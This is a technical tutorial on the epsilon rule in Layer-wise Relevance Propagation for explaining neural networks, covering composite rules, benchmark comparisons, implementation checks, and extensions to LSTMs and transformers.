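If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains half of the positive relevance, the share is 0.5 and the weighted score is 2. A map with the same relevance everywhere has a weighted score of 1.

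| Rules | Pascal VOC, weighted | Pascal VOC, share | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon in dense layers, alpha-1 below | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Alpha-1 throughout | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Same relevance everywhere | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The first two rows differ only in the dense layers. Replacing alpha-1 with LRP-epsilon there raises the weighted score by 79% on Pascal VOC but only 6% on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain that alpha-1 tends to highlight every object in the picture, whichever class the user asks about. This does much more harm when a picture contains several classes than when it contains one. The difference fits the argument about negative contributions well, although the two datasets were also tested with different networks.

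The first and third rows differ almost only in the rule used for the convolutions, because a small epsilon in the dense layers is practically LRP-0. Using alpha-1 instead of LRP-0 there raises the weighted score by 25% on Pascal VOC and 27% on ImageNet. Both parts of the composite therefore help, but the dense layers matter much more for separating classes.

The composite's advantage on ImageNet disappears without the weighting. The unweighted share of relevance inside the box is 0.690 for the composite and 0.699 when alpha-1 is used in every layer. For boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image, the composite leads by 0.347 to 0.306, so alpha-1 must do better on large objects. The weighted average depends heavily on small boxes, because a box covering half the image can score at most 2, while a box covering 1% scores 10 if it contains a tenth of the relevance. Kohlbrenner and colleagues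 write that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods, which is too strong a claim for the ImageNet results.

The results for alpha = 2 are similar on Pascal VOC, at 2.475 for the composite and 1.843 for the uniform rule. On ImageNet, the published table lists uniform alpha-2 twice, with weighted scores of 1.797 and 1.702, and omits the corresponding composite, so one of the two labels is presumably a misprint. The highest weighted scores, 2.716 on Pascal VOC and 1.902 on ImageNet, came from a composite with alpha = 2 and the flat rule in the input layer.

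The test supports using a signed rule in the top layers, with epsilon only for numerical safety. None of this evidence shows that a positive epsilon improves on zero. Kohlbrenner and colleagues left uniform LRP-epsilon out of the table because its results were identical to those of LRP-0, and their composite would presumably have scored the same with LRP-0 in the dense layers.

### What box scores can and cannot establish

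A box score measures whether a map highlights the object, so it is a fair test of an explanation only if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average color. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially when the object was small.

That check holds on average, but not in every case. Samek and colleagues mention a competition-winning model that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. A heatmap that accurately highlighted the tag would get a worse box score than a misleading one that highlighted the horse. People often make heatmaps to catch models making this kind of error.

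The score also doesn't depend on where relevance falls within the box, so a map that puts everything on one ear of a cat can score as well as one that covers the whole animal. It counts only positive relevance, so it doesn't measure whether the blue areas are right, even though the main reason for using a signed rule is to keep negative evidence.

Samek and colleagues wrote in their 2020 review that nobody can generally collect the true explanations for a real network, because an expert would have to understand how the network decides. They instead tested their LRP maps of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with pixel-flipping, and the maps did much better than removing pixels at random. But they tried only one composite per network, so the test doesn't show which layers should use the epsilon rule.

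### A comparison with known answers

Artificial data avoids part of this difficulty, because the researchers decide which inputs determine the class. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, from May 2026, compares LRP rules on such data. A graph neural network takes in a set of connected nodes, such as genes that interact, and each layer updates a node's values from its own values and those of its neighbors.

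The test graphs had 8 to 12 nodes with one number each. In the "hub" task, a central node and its neighbors determined the class. In the "pathway" task it was a connected group of five nodes, in the "cascade" task a chain of five, and in the "needle" task a single node. The networks had three graph convolutions, a step that averages over all nodes, and one dense output layer. The researchers applied each rule throughout and measured the share of absolute relevance on the nodes that determined the class:

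| Task | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.845 | 0.592 |
| Pathway | 0.890 | 0.913 | 0.683 | 0.570 |
| Cascade | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.594 | 0.556 |
| Needle | 0.164 | 0.223 | 0.213 | 0.229 |

In the first three tasks, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma always ranked a correct node first, while the other two rules did so in 60% to 64% of graphs. The network had only one dense layer, so the size of epsilon could matter only in the graph convolutions. LRP-epsilon can therefore work in every layer of a shallow network.

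This study is weaker evidence against positive-only rules in general, because the version it used sets negative inputs to zero before dividing the relevance. In graphs of the negative class, the researchers had pushed the important nodes to negative values, so those nodes could get no relevance. This problem wouldn't arise in hidden layers with ReLU, which have no negative inputs.

The low needle scores may be due more to the network than to the rules, since that network was right in only 80% of cases. In a needle task elsewhere in the same study, where the network made no errors, LRP-epsilon placed 0.651 of the relevance on the correct node.

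The study did not test an epsilon of zero or a composite, and gamma did slightly better than epsilon in every task. Like the photograph test, the study supports keeping negative contributions but does not show that the stabilizer itself improves the map.

### Starting points for different networks

For a deep image classifier with several dense layers, the composite best supported by measurements uses a small epsilon in the dense layers and alpha-1 or alpha-2 in the convolutions. If the map looks noisy, it is reasonable to try filtering the upper convolutions with a larger epsilon, as Montavon does. In a network like ResNet-50, those convolutions are also the only layers where the size of epsilon can affect the pattern for a single class.

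A shallow network may not need a composite. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that using LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in every layer works well for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for reading digits, and for simple fully connected networks. Samek and colleagues note that LRP-epsilon has also worked for a convolutional text classifier.

For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest first trying alpha-1 in every hidden layer, mainly because it has no setting to choose. They used it for the image side of a model that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes. In an earlier quantitative comparison on that type of model, alpha-1 throughout did better than a composite of alpha-beta and epsilon. The model has four convolutional layers followed by at least seven dense layers, so the argument that dense layers are few doesn't apply to it. In such a network, it may be better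 to choose the rule by depth than by layer type, and to use LRP-epsilon only in the last two or three dense layers.

Using alpha-1 in every layer may produce maps that show what is in the picture instead of why the network chose one class over another. Users can check for this by making maps for two plausible classes in the same image. If the maps are nearly identical although the objects are in different places, users can replace alpha-1 with LRP-epsilon in the output layer, then in the layer below it, and so on until the maps differ clearly or become too noisy to read.

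## Implementing the rule and checking the result

LRP-epsilon takes a few lines of code per layer. Many mistakes in the code still produce a plausible heatmap, so the relevance values need checking as well as the heatmap.

### The four steps

The message formula seems to call for a separate number for every connection. In the first dense layer of VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, that would be about 103 million numbers, because 25,088 inputs feed 4,096 neurons. Montavon avoids storing them by splitting the computation into four steps, which need only the layer's weights and one number per neuron. With a signed stabilizer, the steps are:

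```
z = a · W + b
d = z + epsilon * (1 where z >= 0, otherwise -1)   # 1. stabilized forward sum
s = R_upper / d                                    # 2. division
c = s · transpose(W)                               # 3. backward product
R_lower = a * c                                    # 4. multiplication by activations
```

Here a holds the activations of the lower layer, W the weights, b the biases, and R_upper the relevance of the upper neurons. The program runs the network forward once, keeps the activations, and then repeats these steps from the top layer down.

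In the small network with inputs 1 and 2, the hidden neurons have pre-activations of 1 and 3 and relevances of 2 and 3. If only this layer uses an epsilon of 0.2, d is 1.2 and 3.2, s is 1.67 and 0.94, and c is 5.94 and −0.73. Multiplying c by the inputs gives their relevances, 5.94 and −1.46.

Montavon's program for handwritten digits also applies a ReLU to the output layer, which sets negative logits to zero. For a picture of a "2", it prints a score of 0.0 for five of the ten classes. A class with a score of zero has no relevance to pass down, so its map is blank. To study why the network gave a class a negative score, a user has to remove that ReLU.

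### Convolutions and automatic differentiation

Deep learning libraries can compute derivatives automatically, which saves writing step 3 by hand for each type of layer. If s is constant, the derivative of Σ_k z_k · s_k with respect to a_j is

Σ_k w_jk · s_k = c_j

This works for any layer that computes weighted sums, including convolutions and average pooling:

```
a = detach(a), with gradients switched on
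z = layer(a)
d = z + epsilon * (1 where z >= 0, otherwise -1)
s = detach(R_upper / d)
c = gradient of sum(z * s) with respect to a
R_lower = detach(a * c)
```

The detach command makes the library treat a value as a constant. If the code doesn't detach s and epsilon is tiny, z · s is almost exactly R_upper whatever the activations are, so its derivative is close to zero and the map is nearly blank.

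Montavon's version multiplies s by the stabilized sum d instead of z. With a relative epsilon, d includes the root mean square of the pre-activations, which also depends on a. The code therefore detaches the root mean square too.

In the backward pass, Montavon replaces max-pooling with average pooling, which spreads relevance over the whole patch. The result no longer matches gradient-times-input, so the first check below only works without this replacement.

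### The sign of the stabilizer

Montavon, Xiong and colleagues, and *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* all give the epsilon rule with a plain "+ epsilon" in the denominator. Code copied from that formula gives wrong results when pre-activations are negative. For an epsilon of 0.1, the table shows the total relevance that a neuron without a bias passes on, as a multiple of what it received.

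| z_k | Signed stabilizer | Unsigned stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| −0.2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| −0.11 | 0.52 | 11 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | division by zero |
| −0.09 | 0.47 | −9 |
| −0.05 | 0.33 | −1 |

The unsigned term makes relevance grow when the pre-activation is below −0.1, and reverses the sign of every message when the pre-activation is between −0.1 and 0.

This does no harm at inactive ReLU neurons, which receive no relevance under LRP-0, LRP-epsilon, gamma or alpha-beta. Their messages are therefore zero for any nonzero denominator. The flat rule is an exception because it ignores activations and can give relevance to inactive neurons.

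The unsigned term does harm at output neurons with negative logits and in networks with tanh, GELU or leaky ReLU. It can also do harm in residual networks that use ordinary ReLU, because the output of each block's last convolution is added to the block's input before ReLU is applied. If the convolution gives −2 and the block's input is 5, the sum is 3 and the neuron is active. Under LRP-0, the convolution then receives −2/3 of the neuron's relevance, at a pre-activation of −2.

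Numerical libraries usually define the sign of zero as zero, which would remove the stabilizer when the denominator is zero. Defining it as +1 turns 0/0 into 0/epsilon, which is zero. Using −1 would also prevent division by zero, but Bach and colleagues use +1, and *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* defines a special sign function to do the same. The choice between +1 and −1 matters only if a neuron with a pre-activation of zero has nonzero relevance. With contributions of 5 and −5, a relevance of 1 and an epsilon of 0.1, the messages are 50 and −50 under the usual +1 convention, and −50 and 50 if −1 is used.

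### What a software package computes

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, list iNNvestigate, Captum and Zennit among the most popular packages for explaining neural networks. iNNvestigate works with the deep learning library Keras, while Captum and Zennit work with PyTorch. Their own package, innsight, is for R. Its basic rule includes the bias in the denominator, so its results match those of gradient-times-input in ReLU networks.

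A single package can offer several stabilizers. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet*, a tutorial for version 0.5.1, sets a fixed epsilon of 0.000001 for the dense layer in one example. Another example uses an epsilon of 0.1 with an option that scales it to the layer. It also defines a stabilizer for the rules in the other layers, which raises any denominator with a magnitude below 0.000001 to that magnitude and leaves the rest unchanged. This method, called clipping, prevents division by zero with almost no filtering. A neuron whose pre-activation is ten times the threshold loses no relevance under clipping, but would lose 9% if the threshold were added to the denominator.

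The tutorial also shows how easily a meaningless heatmap can look normal. By default, it loads networks with random weights. Its VGG-11 assigns a photograph of a lighthouse to class 632, although the lighthouse class is 437. The code still draws a heatmap for "lighthouse". Checking the prediction first would reveal the error.

Default settings can change between releases, so it is safer to test a package than to rely on its name. A network with a single linear output neuron is enough. Give it two inputs of 1, weights of 2 and 1 and a bias of −1, so that the logit is 2. With a tiny epsilon, the relevances show how the package treats biases and where it starts:

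| Denominator | Starting relevance | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the bias | logit | 2 | 1 |
| Includes the bias | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Leaves out the bias | logit | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Leaves out the bias | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

To find epsilon, remove the bias and use one input of 1 with a small positive weight w. If a fraction f of the starting relevance reaches the input, then

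epsilon = w · (1 − f) / f

If the weight w is 0.001 and the fraction f of relevance that arrives is one half, epsilon is 0.001. If f is the same for every w, the package uses a relative epsilon. If f is exactly 1 down to some weight and then falls, the package clips the denominator at a minimum value instead of adding epsilon to it.

The next test sets the weight to −epsilon. A signed stabilizer then passes on half of the relevance, while an unsigned one divides by zero. The last test uses two inputs of 1 with weights of 1 and −1, which give a pre-activation of zero. If the result isn't a finite number, the package treats the sign of zero as zero.

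### Check 1: compare with gradient-times-input

In a ReLU network, an LRP-epsilon map should match gradient-times-input when epsilon is near zero, provided that every layer, including the first, uses the epsilon rule and relevance starts from the logit. Double-precision arithmetic keeps rounding errors small.

Some difference will remain because epsilon isn't exactly zero. In the small network, with epsilon only in the hidden layer, the first input gets 6.9937 instead of 7 when epsilon is 0.001, and 6.9994 when it is 0.0001. The difference shrinks about tenfold when epsilon does. If it doesn't shrink, the code probably has a mistake:

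| What the comparison shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All values differ by the same factor | Relevance started from 1 instead of the logit |
| The LRP map is nearly blank | The code did not treat s as constant |
| The map contains "not a number" | A denominator is zero, often because sign(0) is 0 |
| The maps match only after all biases are set to zero | The denominator leaves out the biases |
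| The maps match down to a pooling layer but not below it | Average pooling has replaced max-pooling |
| Relevance jumps at every residual block | Both branches received the full relevance |

The equality holds in every layer, so comparing relevance with activation times gradient layer by layer shows where the mistake is. This check can miss an unsigned stabilizer because inactive neurons in a plain ReLU network have no relevance, but the single-neuron test covers that case.

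### Check 2: divide the total by the score

To check the result, one can divide the sum of the input relevances by the class score, or by 1 if the package starts the propagation from 1. In a network without biases, this ratio is 1 under LRP-0, apart from rounding. With a positive epsilon, a ratio of 0.3 means that 70% of the net relevance is missing from the input.

In a network with biases, correct code can give a ratio far from 1, because biases can take or add relevance. A ratio of exactly 1 at a tiny epsilon is more suspicious, since it suggests that the code leaves the biases out of the denominator or shares their relevance among the inputs. The ratio becomes unreliable when the score is close to zero.

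### Check 3: account for each layer

The ratio is a net figure, so large gains and losses can cancel in it. To separate them, calculate what the biases and the stabilizer took in each layer:

biases: Σ_k b_k / (z_k + epsilon · sign(z_k)) · R_k

stabilizer: Σ_k epsilon / (|z_k| + epsilon) · R_k

Both follow from the conservation formula of Bach and colleagues. They and the relevance passed on must add up to the relevance that arrived.

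Suppose the second hidden neuron of the small network has a bias of −1 and the output neuron has a bias of 1. The score is still 5. With an epsilon of 0.2 in both layers, the account is:

| Layer | Arrives | Biases take | Stabilizer takes | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.00 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 3.85 |
| Hidden | 3.85 | −0.87 | 0.50 | 4.22 |

The ratio of input relevance to score is 0.84, a net loss of 16%. The output bias absorbed 0.96 and the hidden bias added 0.87, so the biases almost cancel and the stabilizer accounts for nearly all of the loss.

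If a row doesn't add up, the error is in that layer or in an operation the table leaves out, such as batch normalization or the addition at the end of a residual block. Positive and negative relevance can cancel in the stabilizer column. Repeating the sum with |R_k| in place of R_k shows the total relevance the stabilizer removed, regardless of sign.

### Check 4: change epsilon

Trying several values of epsilon helps test the code as well as choose a setting. When epsilon is far larger than every pre-activation, raising it tenfold should divide the unscaled map by about 10 for each layer that uses it. In the small network, with epsilon in both layers, going from 1,000 to 10,000 should divide every value by about 100. If the values fall only tenfold, one of the layers is not using the new value of epsilon.

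If the relevance map never changes as epsilon varies, the code probably isn't passing the value to any layer. If the map's overall magnitude changes but its pattern doesn't, epsilon may apply only in the output layer. Sudden jumps or reversed signs at particular values of epsilon suggest an unsigned stabilizer. Total relevance can rise with epsilon even in a correct implementation, since the stabilizer can remove more negative relevance than positive.

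These repeats take little time. In *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, an LRP map of a small color photograph took 15.7 milliseconds, compared with 12.7 for gradient-times-input.

### Why scaled heatmaps hide the loss

Because heatmaps are usually scaled to give the strongest pixel full color, a viewer can't tell from the picture that relevance was lost, even if the stabilizer absorbed 99% of it.

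Unscaled totals are also hard to compare across images. Suppose one image has a score of 12 and keeps 90% of its relevance, while another has a score of 6 and keeps 30%. The totals are 10.8 and 1.8, which differ by a factor of six even though the scores differ by a factor of two.

Two classes in the same image can also keep different shares of their relevance. The hidden neurons' pass-through factors are the same for every class, but each class relies on different neurons. With an epsilon of 0.2, a class whose evidence comes through a neuron with a pre-activation of 1.8 keeps 90% of its relevance in that layer, while a class that relies on one with a pre-activation of 0.2 keeps half. If both start the layer with relevance 4, they end with 3.6 and 2.

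Comparisons across images or classes are safer with an epsilon so small that almost no relevance is lost, and with each map's total and score printed beside it. A shared color scale shows the lower total but doesn't correct for unequal losses. Dividing each map by its own total doesn't correct for them either, and when positive and negative relevance nearly cancel, it inflates the map or reverses its signs.

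### Leakage when explaining another class

Bach and colleagues warn that stabilizers make relevance leak, particularly when a user explains a handwritten digit's score for a class other than its own. In their maps, made with LRP-0, the open top of a "4" is evidence for "4" and against "9", because a "9" would have a stroke there.

They don't explain why the leakage is worse for other classes, but it's probably because those classes often have small logits. The picture of a "2" in Montavon's tutorial has a score of 49.1 for "2" and 1.4 for "7". An epsilon of 1 in the output layer would absorb 2% of the relevance for "2" and 42% for "7". That loss only rescales the map. But a wrong class may also depend more on weakly active neurons in the hidden layers, where the stabilizer can change the map's pattern.

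### Avoiding the loss with the alpha-beta rule

Bach and colleagues propose the alpha-beta rule to avoid unbounded messages without losing relevance to a stabilizer. The rule totals positive and negative contributions separately, so they can't cancel in a denominator. Biases still receive a share of the relevance. With contributions of 3 and −1, a bias of 1 and alpha = 1, the first input receives three quarters of the relevance and the bias receives the rest.

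Using separate totals also discards information about how strong the counterevidence is. With alpha = 2, beta = 1 and a relevance of 1, contributions of 5 and −4.8 give messages of 2 and −1, and so do contributions of 5 and −0.1. If a neuron has no negative contributions or negative bias, the negative part is 0/0. If the code sets this to zero, the neuron passes on twice its relevance.

### Relative LRP

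The January 2025 paper *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* removes the small denominator by dividing by the number of inputs. For a dense layer with n inputs, the message is

R_j←k = z_jk / n · R_k

Relative LRP has no epsilon to choose, but it uses the same denominator for every neuron in the layer, as LRP-epsilon does when epsilon is very large. In a purely dense network, it therefore gives the same scaled map that LRP-epsilon approaches as epsilon grows without limit. Applied to the hidden layer of the three-input network from the epsilon sweep, it gives relevances in the proportions 12 : 9 : −4.8. Its maps still depend on how training happened to scale each neuron.

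The paper describes conservation as holding up to a factor. That factor depends on the pre-activations, so it varies between images and classes, and the relevance totals can't be compared across them.

Residual blocks also produce artifacts in the map, because relevance comes out of their two branches at different scales. The remedy is to rescale each branch so that the total relevance entering it equals the total leaving it. This rescaling divides by a total that can be close to zero, and the paper acknowledges that skip connections therefore bring back division by small values.

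The evidence for better maps is limited. In one test, the researchers kept only the most relevant pixels of digits on gray backgrounds, blackened the rest and measured the network's accuracy. All the methods, including LRP-0, quickly passed 95%. The researchers tried epsilon values of 0.001 and 0.01, so the test didn't include the large values at which the epsilon rule most resembles Relative LRP.

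### Returning the relevance to the inputs

Xiong and colleagues keep the total constant by normalizing the messages of each neuron. They add a small epsilon to every contribution and divide by the sum of the results. In their basic form, without the gamma rule's extra weight on positive connections, a neuron with n inputs sends

R_j←k = (z_jk + epsilon) / (Σ_i z_ik + n · epsilon) · R_k

These messages always sum to R_k. Splitting the numerator divides each message into two parts. The part with z_jk is an LRP-epsilon message with a stabilizer of n · epsilon and no bias, and the other part returns the absorbed relevance equally to the inputs.

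For the contradictory neuron with contributions of 5 and −4.8, an epsilon of 0.1 gives messages of 12.75 and −11.75, compared with 12.5 and −12 under LRP-epsilon with a stabilizer of 0.2. The messages sum to 1 again, but they are still large and opposite in sign. An input that contributed nothing would also receive relevance. The stabilizer grows with the number of inputs, so an epsilon of 0.000001 gives a stabilizer of about 0.025 in a layer with 25,088 inputs.

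The method also requires the sum in the denominator to be positive, which isn't guaranteed even for active ReLU neurons. If the contributions sum to −0.5 and the bias is 1, the neuron is active, but a denominator that leaves out the bias is positive only if epsilon exceeds 0.5.

Xiong and colleagues show why total relevance should stay constant over time, using a recurrent network that reads 100 time steps, of which only the input at step 80 determines the class. Their normalized relevance is highest at that step, while unnormalized relevance explodes at the early steps. However, they used an alpha-beta rule with alpha = 1.5 and beta = 0, which multiplies relevance by 1.5 at each step. They didn't test LRP-epsilon, which would tend to shrink relevance instead.

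Normalizing every neuron also undoes the filtering. The weak neuron with two contributions of 0.1 passes on half of its relevance under LRP-epsilon with a stabilizer of 0.2. After normalization it passes on all of it, 0.5 to each input, as under LRP-0. Dividing only the finished map by its total would preserve the filter but also the unequal losses. Someone who needs exact totals therefore has little reason to use a large epsilon. Keeping the filter means accepting the losses and reporting them.

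## Recurrent networks and transformers

In a ReLU network, a neuron with a negative pre-activation is inactive and passes on no relevance. Recurrent networks mostly use tanh, which turns a pre-activation of −0.1 into an activation of about −0.1, and many transformer layers have no activation function. Neurons with either positive or negative pre-activations can therefore pass on relevance, and small denominators of either sign can occur, so these networks need the signed stabilizer.

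As in a ReLU network, a small denominator does little harm if the neuron's relevance is also small. It becomes a problem when the rule for another part of the network assigns high relevance to a neuron whose value is near zero.

### LSTMs

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. LSTMs were the leading networks for speech and text before transformers. At each step, a memory cell updates its state c_t:

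c_t = i_t · z_t + f_t · c_(t−1)

The cell input z_t is the tanh of a weighted sum of the current word and the network's previous output. The input gate i_t and the forget gate f_t are numbers between 0 and 1, each computed from its own weighted sum. They control how much the cell takes in and how much it keeps.

Researchers settled on LRP-epsilon for the weighted sums, which are linear. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* cites five earlier studies of recurrent networks that used it. The rule suits these networks because tanh produces negative activations, while the usual gamma and alpha-beta formulas assume positive inputs. The rule also keeps evidence against a class, such as the word "boring" in a favorable film review.

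In a recurrent network, the same bias absorbs relevance at every step. If the current word contributes 0.3 to a neuron, the previous output 0.5 and the bias 0.2 at each step, the bias absorbs 20% of the relevance at the last step, 20% of the half passed back to the step before, and so on. Over a long sentence, the bias absorbs about 40% of the relevance in total and the words receive about 60%.

The stabilizer also acts at every step. If all the relevance of a product goes to the cell input and none to the gate, and epsilon is zero, the cell input from T steps ago has relevance

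R = (product of the T forget gates since then) · (its contribution i · z) · c

where c is the same for every step. With forget gates of 0.9, an input from 20 steps ago keeps about 12% of the weight of the latest one, because the network itself has forgotten the rest. A stabilizer in the sum for c_t adds a second loss. If the cell state stays near 1, an epsilon of 0.001 leaves 98% of the relevance after 20 steps, but an epsilon of 0.1 leaves only 15%. A large epsilon would make early words look unimportant even if the network remembered them perfectly.

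The products of gates and signals need a different rule, and the 2019 chapter compared four. "Signal-take-all" gives all the relevance to the signal, such as the cell input, and none to the gate. Of the other three, one splits it equally, one in proportion to the two pre-activations, and one in proportion to their absolute values. The signed proportional rule also has a small denominator when the two pre-activations nearly cancel. With a gate pre-activation of 2 and a signal pre-activation of −1.99, the sum is 0.01 and the fractions are 200 and −199. This helps explain why this was the variant that needed an epsilon of 0.2 on the sentiment task.

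One test used networks with a single memory cell and 17 parameters, trained to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. A correct explanation gives each of the two numbers relevance in line with its value and gives the rest of the sequence none. The researchers trained 50 networks and averaged the results:

| Rule for products | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
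|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Equal split | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Proportional to absolute values | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% |
| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |

Epsilon was zero throughout, so the whole difference comes from the rule for products. Gradient-times-input did almost as well as signal-take-all. On the subtraction task, only these two methods had a correlation near 1 for the first number and near −1 for the second.

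The researchers also deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, in order of relevance. Signal-take-all identified the important words about as well as deleting each word in turn and measuring the effect. The other three rules did little better than chance.

Signal-take-all can fail when a gate carries information. In a simple game, coins counted only after the player had picked up a moneybag, and the network used its input gate to register the pickup. Signal-take-all assigned no relevance to the pickup, while the equal and proportional splits assigned it some. The chapter also proposes changing the network so that cell inputs are always positive. Positive and negative terms then can't cancel in the memory cell and produce small denominators there.

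### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network used in large language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to that vector. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block processes each token separately.

In the attention block, linear layers compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The block then takes the weighted sum of the values and passes it through one more linear layer. Normalization layers keep the vectors at a standard size.

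*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalization as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, often called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, which is signal-take-all again. No relevance then reaches the queries and keys. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, gave these parts rules of their own:

| Part | Rule in AttnLRP |
|---|---|
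| Linear layers | LRP-epsilon (with some gamma in image models) |
| Activation functions | Pass all relevance through unchanged |
| Products (queries with keys, weights with values) | LRP-epsilon for the sum, then half to each factor |
| Softmax | Gradient-times-input |
| Normalization | Treat the divisor as a constant |

Products need the extra step because LRP-epsilon alone would count their relevance twice. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 is multiplied by a value of 4, and the product has relevance 2. LRP-epsilon assigns the full 2 to the weight when the value is held fixed, and the full 2 to the value when the weight is held fixed, for a total of 4. AttnLRP assigns 1 to each, which keeps the total at 2.

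Normalization causes the opposite problem. Doubling every entry of a vector hardly changes its normalized version, so the gradient in that direction is almost zero and gradient-times-input loses nearly all the relevance. Treating the divisor as a constant avoids this. (Normalization layers have an epsilon in their own formula, but that number belongs to the network and has nothing to do with LRP.)

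A bad rule for softmax can make the stabilizer ineffective in the next step of the backward pass. Some earlier methods passed relevance straight through softmax from each output to the matching input. An attention score of exactly zero still produces a positive weight, so it could receive relevance, say 1. If that score is the sum of contributions of 3 and −3, the next step divides by epsilon alone. With an epsilon of 0.000001, the relevance messages are 3 million and −3 million.

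Achtibat and colleagues saw this happen in Llama 2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters. Relevance values reached about 10^15 in size, compared with about 4 under AttnLRP, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. A larger epsilon would have shrunk the numbers, but the fault was in giving relevance to inputs that had contributed nothing. In AttnLRP, softmax input i receives

x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

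where x_i is the input and s_i is the softmax output. An input of zero gets zero relevance.

### How well AttnLRP works

Achtibat and colleagues applied pixel-flipping to tokens and scored each method by the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. For Llama 2-7b on Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and gradient-times-input 0.18. They also tested whether the most relevant token was part of the answer to a question. For Mixtral 8x7b, which uses softmax to route each token to some of several feed-forward blocks, this was true in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP.

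They then replaced CP-LRP's rules one type of layer at a time. The Wikipedia score rose from 7.85 to 9.49 with the new attention rules, and to 10.93 with the new rule for products in the feed-forward blocks. The linear layers used the epsilon rule throughout, so the gains came from the new rules for the other parts.

Their epsilon is meant to be far smaller than the neuron's output, so that it absorbs a negligible share of relevance. Low-precision arithmetic can reduce that share further. They ran their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which 1 + 0.001 rounds to 1.

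Image models need more than the epsilon rule alone. For the vision transformer ViT-B-16, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule in every linear layer and 6.06 with the gamma rule added. The best mixture found kept the epsilon rule for the linear layers inside attention and used the gamma rule elsewhere, with gamma set to 0.25 for the convolution and 0.05 for the other linear layers. Language models didn't show the noise seen in the vision transformer, and the suspected reason is that text is discrete. Like the comparisons on convolutional networks, the ViT-B-16 comparison doesn't test whether a large epsilon would have helped.

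### One rule for each operation

LXT, the software for AttnLRP, needs separate code for each model family. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. DynamicLRP follows the record of operations that deep learning software keeps for computing gradients. That record often leaves out values that LRP needs, such as the two terms of an addition. When this happens, DynamicLRP postpones the step, looks for the values further back and then finishes the calculation.

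DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations recorded in 15 networks for images, text and sound. On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a removal test. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 0.96 GB. On VGG-16, it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for the Zennit package, and was slower than Zennit. In question answering, the most relevant token was within the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for the language model RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large.

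DynamicLRP stabilizes different operations in different ways. For linear layers, the paper's formula has a plain "+ epsilon", which is risky in a transformer because so many neurons have negative pre-activations. For the addition of a and b, it splits relevance by absolute size:

R_a = |a| / (|a| + |b|) · R

The fraction can't exceed 1, so cancellation doesn't inflate the relevance. But the rule also hides whether the two terms have opposite signs. If a is 5 and b is −4, the basic rule gives them 5 and −4 times the relevance, while this rule gives them 0.56 and 0.44 times the relevance. Bach and colleagues objected to the same kind of split in a linear classifier for this reason.

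Lee and Millan Arias state conservation separately for each operation, so the relevance of an operation's inputs should equal the relevance of its outputs. The tokens' relevance still need not add up to the logit, because biases and epsilon absorb some of it and the AttnLRP softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance. The paper doesn't report how much relevance reaches the tokens.

*Revisiting LRP*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, identifies another way relevance is lost. It points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers break conservation by ignoring positional encoding, the part of the model that represents the order of the tokens. The total relevance at a transformer's input is therefore a poor guide to how much the stabilizer absorbed, and a layer-by-layer account is more reliable.

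### Computing the rule without a fraction

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue that the linear layers of a transformer don't need epsilon. They change only the activation functions, products and normalization layers, keeping the outputs the same but altering the gradients. Multiplying activations by the altered gradients then gives LRP relevance.

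For a linear layer, this works for the same reason that LRP-0 equals gradient-times-input in a ReLU network. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 5 and −5.01, so its pre-activation is −0.01, and the altered gradient at the neuron is 2. Its relevance is the product of the two, −0.02. LRP-0 calculates the message for the first contribution as 5 / (−0.01) · (−0.02) = 10. The gradient version calculates it without dividing, as 5 · 2 = 10.

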